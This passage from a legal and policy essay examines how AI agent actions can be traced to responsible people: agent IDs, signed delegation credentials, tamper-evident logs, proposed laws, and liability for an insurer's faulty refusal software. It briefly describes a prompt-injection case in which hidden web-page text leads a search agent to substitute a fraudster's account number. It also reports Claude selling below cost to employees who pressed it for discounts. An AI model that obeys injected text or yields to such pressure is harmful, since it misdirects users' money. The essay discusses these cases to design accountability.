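The agent then needs an identity more specific than the name of its model, which thousands of customers may use. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the system available to anyone who deals with it. The ID should also point to the model version, instructions and tools in use at the time, because an operator can change all three without changing the agent's name.

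Anybody can type a name or a number, so the agent has to sign each message with a secret key held by its operator. Others use the matching public key to check that the message was signed with that secret key and that nobody altered it afterward. The signature does not show whether the signer had stolen the key.

The next link is to the principal. For a company, this should mean both the company and the employee who gave the instruction. The record also needs to state what the agent may do, how much it may spend, when its authority ends and when it must ask permission. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed a form of "authenticated delegation" with three linked credentials, one for the user, one for the agent and one for what the user has allowed the agent to do. It builds on the technology that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password.

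An agent that delegates to a sub-agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. Software can check that the sub-agent's spending limit, permitted actions and expiry date all fall within those of the delegating agent. However, this check doesn't limit total spending. If an agent with a £600 limit gives three sub-agents a £600 limit each, every permission passes the check, but together they can spend £1,800. Splitting the budget into three shares of £200 would prevent this, but then none of them could buy a £540 fridge. A better solution is for one party, most naturally the bank, to keep a running total of spending under the original instruction.

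A log is poor evidence if the company that keeps it can quietly edit it. Engineers can make edits visible with a hash, a short fingerprint of each entry that changes if anyone alters a single character. The fingerprint of each entry also covers the one before:

*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the function that computes the fingerprint and *h*ₙ is the fingerprint of entry *n*. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The company could recalculate them all, so it must regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider such as a regulator. If it does this every hour, it can still change up to an hour of entries unnoticed. The method also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start, or an action that the company never logged. Investigators can find those only by comparing the log with somebody else's record, such as the bank's.

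Somebody then has to keep the log long enough, and the people who need it must be able to get it. In England a person usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may destroy the evidence long before a dispute begins. An affected person may not know that an agent was involved or who ran it. Every action could carry a reference number that works like a car's number plate, which anyone can write down but only certain authorities can use to look up the owner.

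### One payment through three agents

Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to buy a replacement fridge for no more than £600 and have it delivered by Friday. The agent uses a search agent to find one and a payment agent from another company to pay for it. The table shows a complete record and some ways it could fail.

| Step | What the record holds | Where the chain could break |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gives the instruction | The café's company number, the owner's verified login, the £600 limit and the Friday deadline | An employee used the owner's unlocked laptop |
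| The main agent accepts | Its ID, operator, model version and signature | The operator updates the model at noon, but the record still shows the old version |
| It hires the search agent | Permission to read shops' pages but not to spend, linked to the owner's instruction | The search agent has no verified operator and disappears after replying |
| The search agent picks a fridge | The pages it read, the seller, the price of £540 and the seller's account number | It keeps only a summary of the pages |
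| The main agent hires the payment agent | Permission for one payment of up to £540 to that account before 6 p.m. | The payment company never checks whether the owner allowed this |
| The payment agent pays | The amount, account, time and signature, and the bank's own entry | The connection fails, the agent tries again and it pays twice |
| The owner gets a receipt | A reference number that links all the earlier records | The records sit with three companies, and one deletes its part after 30 days |

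If each of the six handovers before the receipt leaves a proper record 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 6% of purchases will have a gap somewhere. Some of the failures are easy to prevent. The bank could refuse to honour the same single-use permission twice. A running total would also catch the second payment, since £1,080 is well over the owner's limit.

A manipulated web page is harder to deal with. Suppose the seller's listing contains hidden text that makes the search agent copy a fraudster's account number. Every signature is valid, each permission is narrower than the one before, and the chain leads back to the café owner, who did nothing wrong. To find out what happened, investigators need the page as the search agent saw it. Victims therefore need more than a record of who authorised the payment, and a law that required only that record would often lead investigators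 to the wrong person.

### A company run by AI and owned by people

Arbel and colleagues propose tracing AI actions to people through a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and public keys, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

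A managing AI would start with a master key that lets it do anything the A-corp may legally do, and could issue narrower tokens to other AIs. In the internet example, one copy of the assistant might get a token to inspect network settings, and another a token to spend up to $100. A shop or bank would check the token's signature against the registry and refuse anything outside the token's limits. It would not need to know whether it was dealing with the same copy as yesterday. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in a similar way billions of times a day.

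FBI investigators could trace the connection's token to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner. The A-corp could not escape responsibility by saying that one of the copies had exceeded its instructions, because the law would treat every action taken with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own.

That rule makes tracing simple, but it is hard on anyone whose keys are stolen. Under British payment law, by contrast, use of the right credentials does not by itself prove that the customer authorised a payment. The British rule seems fairer for a café owner with one agent, but the stricter rule is more reasonable for a business that runs thousands of agents and can afford to guard its keys.

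The A-corp also has a more ambitious purpose, which Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identity, or sorting AIs into separate agents with stable goals. The law could then deter the AIs themselves as well as their owners. They argue that an AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals. If a court could take the A-corp's assets for harm done in its name, the managing AI would give important permissions only to AIs that shared its goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

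This might work over many years among competent agents, but A-corps that failed along the way would harm other people. Tracing does not depend on it, however, because a government could set up the registry and require agents to carry credentials without letting AIs run companies.

Human ownership may also be the wrong place for the chain to end. If a large bank owned an A-corp, its ultimate human owners would be thousands of shareholders, none of whom chose the software. The manager who runs that part of the bank would be much more useful to an investigator.

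Arbel and colleagues propose eventually making registration compulsory for AIs that act in public and requiring businesses to check an agent's credentials. They doubt that customers' preferences alone would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to ask for its credentials. An agent can give false information about who it belongs to. Some businesses, such as those that launder money, would rather not know, and many honest ones would skip the check if it slowed them down or drove customers away.

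### What existing rules and bills require

| Text | Status | What it covers | Must the record name a person for every action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding law, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Logs of events in high-risk systems | No, although logs of remote biometric identification must identify the people who verify the results |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Proposed; in a Senate committee | Records of what consumers' agents do on large platforms | No |
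| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Proposed; its standards would be voluntary for most organisations | Inventories of agents, proof of who built and runs them, and logs | No such duty in its sponsor's summary |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance | Agents' identities, permissions and human accountability | No |

#### The AI Act

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A regulator can demand the provider's logs. Someone refused a loan has no express right to the logs under the Act, but can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

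The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a named person in its rules for remote biometric identification, under which the log must identify the people who confirm a match. This requirement does not extend to credit scoring, so a bank's log could meet Article 12 without naming the loan officer who approved a refusal.

Many agents will have no logging duty. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The café owner's shopping agent, for example, is almost certainly not high-risk.

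#### The two American bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) began as a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June. It would let people choose an agent to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers, and its main aim is competition between agents. Even so, the draft has some of the most detailed tracing rules in any of these texts:

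- The agent may act only with the user's express authorisation, which must be documented, limited in scope and revocable.
- It must keep real-time records of what it does for the user and hand them over on request.
- It may not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically agreed, and the second agent then has the same duties.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would have 180 days to find or write standards for delegation credentials, revocation and auditable records.

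Under the rule on passing authority, the café's main agent could not hire another company's payment agent without the owner's specific consent. But the records go to the user, not to a stranger the agent has harmed, and the draft lets the user have them deleted. A user whose agent had defrauded somebody could therefore erase much of the evidence, unless the platform or the bank kept its own records.

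DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes a registry that the Federal Trade Commission would run to track designations and list trusted providers. Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* says the scheme's prerequisites, including ways for agents to protect privacy and security, "are not yet in place".

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill as introduced does not cover agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. In those cases, the platform would not know there was an agent to trace.

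The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns agents inside an organisation's own network. It was introduced on 9 September, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Under the bill, NIST would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it and revoking its access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs and that NIST would have a year to produce them.

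Most organisations could ignore these standards, but federal agencies and contractors would have to apply them when buying and using agents. The standards could still have a wide effect, because a supplier that adds proper logs for the government may well sell the same product to everybody else. However, an agent's "operator" will usually be a company, so the company's own records would have to identify the employee.

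#### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is separate from the financial regulator's AI guidelines and planned "know your agent" protocol. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can reach, decide which actions need human approval and allocate responsibility among the people involved. Under the framework, an agent should have its own identity, which the organisation can link to a user, a supervising agent or a department. The agent should have no more authority than the person delegating to it, and the organisation should record the delegation.

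This comes closer to a complete chain than the AI Act does, but it is voluntary. Linking an agent to a department is realistic for a large company, where several employees may share one agent, but an investigator would still have to identify the person within the department.

### Shared control and incomplete evidence

The café owner chose the budget, one company ran the main agent, another built its model and a third made the payment. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that agents make it worse, because development and use are spread over many organisations. If the law requires a company to name one person, it may put forward a junior employee who had no real control, whom Crootof and colleagues call a "liability sponge".

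A record can avoid this by listing everyone's role instead of naming one culprit. For the fridge, it would identify who gave the instruction, who operated each agent, who supplied the model and who, if anyone, approved the payment. It should also show what each of them could have changed. Courts can then decide who is responsible for the loss.

Even a perfect log may not explain why an agent acted as it did. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A sales log would show the price and the buyer, but not why Claude agreed. Saving the employees' messages would help show what persuaded it. Investigators could also rerun the same model with the same inputs, if the company still has it, though the answer may differ each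 time. The agent's own account of its reasons is a useful lead but may be inaccurate.

The evidence is also often held by someone other than the party that needs it. The deployer knows what it asked the agent to do, while the provider knows how it trained the model and what changed in the last update. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to widen this gap in knowledge, and doubt that requiring providers to disclose information will close it.

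Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with suppliers of AI agents. A bank can insist on such terms, but a café has to accept whatever the supplier offers, so a tracing duty would need to bind suppliers directly. If a supplier objects that the evidence is a trade secret, an authority or a court could decide how much of it the other side may see, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

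### Privacy, small users and which actions to trace

A full record of what an agent does for someone could reveal their illnesses, debts, religion and political donations. It would also attract hackers, and governments that want to know who organised a protest. Arbel and colleagues reply that the other party to a transaction need not learn whom the agent acts for. A shop that accepts a credit card checks that the card is valid, and the bank discloses the cardholder's identity only if a legal process requires it. They also stress that people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks.

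That protects people from shops better than it protects them from the state or from whoever runs the registry. The danger would be smaller if the registry held only the link between a credential and its owner, and the agent's operator kept the details. For sensitive documents, the shared log could contain only the fingerprint, which would let a court check later that the operator has produced the genuine document. A bare fingerprint offers little protection for something short, such as a date of birth, because anyone could compute the fingerprint of every possible date and find the match.

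Registration could also burden people who run their own agents. Warner's draft counts a user who operates an agent on their own behalf as a provider, so a hobbyist running open-source software at home would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's interface. The FTC could accept a self-attested registration, which would make registering easier, but the duties that come with it, including reasonable security and real-time records, are more demanding.

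Compulsory registration might therefore burden careful hobbyists while missing the people it is most meant to catch, since a criminal can run an open model without registering it. Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent without credentials would struggle to obtain money or computing power, because legitimate sellers would refuse to deal with it. Such refusals should work reasonably well against an agent that needs a bank account. They would do little against agents that break in, as happened at Hugging Face, because intruders gain access without presenting credentials. Logs kept by the developer and the victim are more useful in such cases.

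A narrower duty would answer many of these objections. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure; activities that can injure strangers, such as driving; and industries where one side knows far more than the other. Identity rules already differ by industry, and are stricter for banks than for coffee shops.

The law could also require a full chain for certain actions instead of certain industries. The requirement might apply when an agent moves a substantial sum, changes someone's treatment or legal position, discloses sensitive data, deletes something irreplaceable or gives another agent the power to do any of these. Only a handful of the hundreds of steps in buying the fridge would qualify. The agent could delete a draft search query at once, but somebody would have to keep the instruction, the permissions,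 the page with the account number and the record of the payment.

Any threshold gives people a reason to keep each action just below it. If the law requires tracing for payments over £1,000, an agent can send £10,000 in 20 payments of £500, so the threshold should apply to the total under one instruction. Small actions can also do harm that a total in pounds wouldn't show, such as when an AI secretary repeatedly declines one student's requests for a meeting. For these, the operator could keep a simple log of every action for a few months and preserve the relevant part as soon as somebody complains.

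## Holding the traced person responsible

A complete record of an AI decision will usually name several people and companies, and a court must still decide which of them should be held responsible for the harm. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a spinal scan for a woman with new back pain. She had breast cancer four years ago, which makes such pain a warning sign, but her file mentions it only in a scanned letter that the software cannot read. A physician employed by the insurer signs the refusal after 20 seconds. Three weeks later a hospital finds a tumour pressing on her spinal cord, and she never fully recovers the use of her legs.

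The log leads to four parties who might be held responsible: the physician who reviewed the case, the insurer, the software's provider, and the executive who told reviewers to finish 900 files a day, or one every 24 seconds in a six-hour day.

### What each kind of responsibility requires

| Kind | What the person must have known or controlled | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | They should have foreseen this kind of harm and did not take reasonable care to prevent it | Compensation |
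| Strict liability | Their care is irrelevant; for a product, the victim generally has to prove a defect that caused the harm | Compensation |
| Liability of an employer or principal | Somebody acting for them was at fault while doing their job or using their authority | Compensation |
| Professional discipline | They fell below their profession's standards, even if nobody suffered harm | A warning, conditions on practice or loss of a licence |
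| Criminal guilt | Usually intent, knowledge or recklessness | A fine or prison |

The reviewer looks negligent because a careful physician would have opened the letter. But nobody can read a file properly in 24 seconds, and a physician who refused to work at that pace might have lost the job. Some American courts might also hold that a physician who never treated the woman owed her no duty of care. A medical board may have an easier case. In 1997 an Arizona appeal court held that the state's board could investigate an insurer's medical director for refusing to approve gallbladder surgery, because the refusal was a medical decision.

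The insurer is liable for its physician's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, and it may itself be negligent for setting an impossible pace. Employer liability is harder to apply to the software, because a program is not an employee and cannot be at fault. Baker McKenzie points to the law of agency, under which a company can be liable for what it authorised and for what its conduct led others to believe it had authorised. A refusal on the insurer's letterhead gives the patient good reason to believe the insurer authorised it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

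The woman may not get much money even if she wins against the insurer. If she has coverage through a private employer, a federal law called ERISA generally limits her recovery to the benefit the insurer withheld, here the price of a scan. A hospital that used the same software to ration its own scans would generally lack this protection.

If the provider knew the program couldn't read scanned letters and didn't tell the insurer, the woman can argue that it sold a defective product without a warning. If the manual warned clearly, more of the blame belongs to the insurer. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. But UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a court let a product liability claim over a chatbot app go ahead.

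To hold an executive personally liable for the company's wrong, the woman would have to show that the executive took part in it, for instance by keeping the 900-file target after reviewers complained. A criminal charge would normally require proof that the executive knew of the danger or consciously ignored it.

American food and drug law has an exception that lets courts convict people for violations they had the power to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to correct the problem. The fine was $250, and such a conviction is easier to defend when the penalty is that small.

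### When nobody was careless

Suppose the software could read letters, had passed every reasonable test, and still failed in this case for a reason nobody anticipated. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of case a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns from experience can change its own rules after it leaves the factory, so both may have too little control to be blamed fairly. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

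*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a legal version with several agents. A user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. No one can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not supervise the copying, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

The gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggested. Many current systems don't learn between updates, although they can still surprise their makers. More importantly, an insurer can predict that some refusals will be wrong even if it cannot predict which ones. Negligence usually requires people to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it will happen. The law also deals with animals that nobody fully controls. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard proposal to treat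 AI systems somewhat like dogs, so that a hospital could answer for a risky system it uses as an owner answers for a pit bull. The proposal is harder to apply to "wolves", dangerous systems without an identifiable owner.

Mukherjee and Chang would use the system's design as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine what goals the software pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. If the provider had trained the refusal software mainly to cut spending and given it no way to flag an unreadable page, this would count against the provider even without an email showing that anyone intended harm.

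### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite problem is blaming somebody who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, because blaming them shields the system. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on their control panel showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, and the valve was stuck open.

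The 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, is a less clear-cut case. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, as Mukherjee and Chang recount, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that the driver had been watching a phone, and that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers.

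The driver could have looked at the road, so the person blamed was not entirely powerless. But Uber had designed a job in which one person watched a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at such jobs. The physician with 24 seconds per file had less control than the driver, but would be the easiest person to blame because the physician's signature is on the refusal.

### Whose control is meaningful

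The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Tracing is stricter than traceability, because the person identified by a complete log may not have understood the system.

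Software that cannot read the letter fails the tracking condition, because any physician would treat earlier cancer as a reason to order the scan. The reviewer fails the tracing condition if nobody explained that the software skips scanned pages. A product manager at the provider might pass if they knew this, even though they never saw the woman's file. These conditions therefore favour assigning responsibility to whoever understood the system and could have changed it, rather than to the person closest to the decision.

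The conditions don't specify whose reasons the system should follow. The insurer wants to save money and the patient wants a diagnosis, and software can track the insurer's reasons very well. The conditions also don't specify how to divide compensation between several people who each had some control.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply to Matthias is that someone can agree to be responsible before anything goes wrong. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility for a military robot's actions in advance, even without causing them. Companies can do this too, as the maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR did when it accepted liability by contract.

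Accepting responsibility in advance works well for compensation, because a promise to pay doesn't depend on having done anything wrong, though there must be enough money to cover the promise. It works badly for guilt. If a hospital director agreed in advance to go to prison for any fatal error by the hospital's software, the director would still be punished for a death they may have done everything possible to prevent.

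### What California and the EU have changed

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

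In a California court, neither the insurer nor the provider could avoid liability by arguing that the software acted alone. But the provider could still blame the physician who signed, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, which would bring back part of the responsibility gap. AB 316 also gives the woman no new ground for suing, so she would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

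The EU's new product liability rules give victims more help. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the victim shows that they are likely.

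A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a provider may face this presumption if its design makes effective human oversight impossible.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A European patient in the woman's position could try to claim from the provider, though a court would have to decide how much physical safety people can expect from an insurer's administrative software. Someone refused a loan could not claim under the directive. It also does not normally apply to an insurer or bank that merely uses someone else's system.

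The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered more of these cases by making fault, including a deployer's, easier to prove. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and it has no successor, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026). Victims who want to sue a deployer therefore depend mostly on national law.

### Federal bills in the United States

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that courts have few precedents for dividing damages between the company that built an agent and the one that used it. The main federal hacking law also requires proof of intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent could do something that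 would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Members of Congress put forward several answers in 2025 and 2026, none of which had become law by early November:

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI developers. A deployer sued under it could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
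- The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, covers only hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.
- The CLAIM Act, a discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October, would make developers answer for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports.
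- A Senate draft from September would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on the final wording, it might displace AB 316.

These proposals would treat the refused scan differently. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not apply. The AI LEAD Act could shield the insurer from a product claim even though the insurer set the 900-file target. Under strict liability of the kind Trahan proposes, the woman would not have to prove what the provider knew, but the liability would fall on developers, so the insurer would have no extra reason to slow its reviewers down.

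Pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, plan legislation that may clarify when AI companies are liable, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto the legislation.

### A person or an organisation

An organisation is usually a better choice than an individual to pay compensation. It chose the software, it keeps the savings from automation, and it can buy insurance against large claims. A physician ordered to pay $2 million for a patient's lost career and lifelong care might go bankrupt before paying most of it.

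Liability also gives an organisation a reason to fix the system, but only if victims get paid. Suppose the insurer refuses 100,000 requests a year, and 100 of those refusals each cause $200,000 of harm. Reviewing each file for four more minutes would cost about $1 million at $150 an hour. If this prevented ten of the injuries, it would avoid $2 million of harm. But if fewer than half of the injured patients win full compensation, rushing is cheaper for the insurer. This is a realistic worry because patients seldom contest refusals.

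Penalties for individuals can work where a company would treat damages as a running cost. The executive who set the target may have collected a bonus and left before the first lawsuit. Personal responsibility gives the next executive a reason to ask how long reviewers need to read a file. Britain's Senior Managers regime holds senior managers personally responsible, and the FCA forbids firms to pay or insure their managers' regulatory fines. Allowing firms to do so would remove much of the deterrent. Threatening the reviewer is less useful, because the reviewer can't hire more staff. A frightened physician might approve everything, or demand more tests than patients need.

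Naming a person also creates an opportunity for abuse. A company could pay a physician generously to sign every refusal and take the blame when something goes wrong. The company benefits from this only if the physician's responsibility replaces its own, so a law that holds a named individual responsible should leave the organisation fully liable too.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, offers a model state bill that addresses the same problem between companies. Developers, distributors and deployers could each have to pay the victim in full, and would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Suppose a court assigned $1.2 million of the woman's $2 million to the provider and $800,000 to the insurer. If the provider went bankrupt, the insurer would have to pay the woman the full $2 million. The model bill would also void contracts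 that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

### Liability as a sign of real oversight

A client cannot tell from finished work whether skilled people were ready to correct the AI. Bauer models a provider that tries to prove they were by promising to pay if the work fails. This promise costs more for a provider without good reviewers, because its work fails more often, so clients can tell the two kinds of provider apart if the promised payment is large enough.

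In the model, the provider's promised payment has to make up for failures the client cannot prove. If a failure costs $10,000 and the client can prove 60% of failures, the provider must promise about $16,700 for each proven one. The provider must be able to pay this, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss. English courts may enforce such a clause if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer argues that courts will recognise an interest in maintaining human backup only if a market for it already exists, but that this market depends on courts enforcing the promises. If insurers stop covering AI risks for long enough, the market can collapse and may not return even after they resume cover.

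The argument depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. Bauer calibrated the key legal values instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. A computer has checked the core proofs, which confirms the logic but not the assumptions. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and publishes a book based on this line of work, and so stands to profit if companies worry about how to prove oversight.

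Even if the model is right, it does little for the woman with back pain, because the provider would make its promise to the insurer and she would not be a party to the contract. Under the model, the United States is also among the countries where courts enforce only compensation, which is too little for the signal to work.

### What a named person would need

A duty to name a person behind every AI action could fall on a reviewer or on somebody more senior. It would be fair only if that person had:

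- Authority to change a single result and to suspend the system for a whole group of cases, without permission from anyone whose bonus depends on its speed.
- Enough time for each decision, and the power to turn work away when there is too much of it.
- The system's known faults and past errors, along with evidence about the case that did not come from the system.
- Protection from dismissal or demotion for overriding the system, and a real chance to decline the role.
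- Access to the logs when defending a decision, even after leaving the company.
- Legal costs and insurance paid for by the employer, except where the person acted deliberately or recklessly.
- Responsibility only for the period and the matters they controlled.

California already requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur doing their job, which covers part of the cost. The other powers are harder to guarantee by law, because a company can grant them on paper but discourage anyone from using them. A regulator could ask when the named person last stopped the system or refused extra work, and what happened to them afterwards.

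The physician with 900 files a day lacks most of what is on the list. If the insurer will not allow more time, the named person should be the executive who set the target. No one has time to examine each payment when an agent makes thousands a minute, so the fair person to name is whoever set the agent's limits and could have lowered them.
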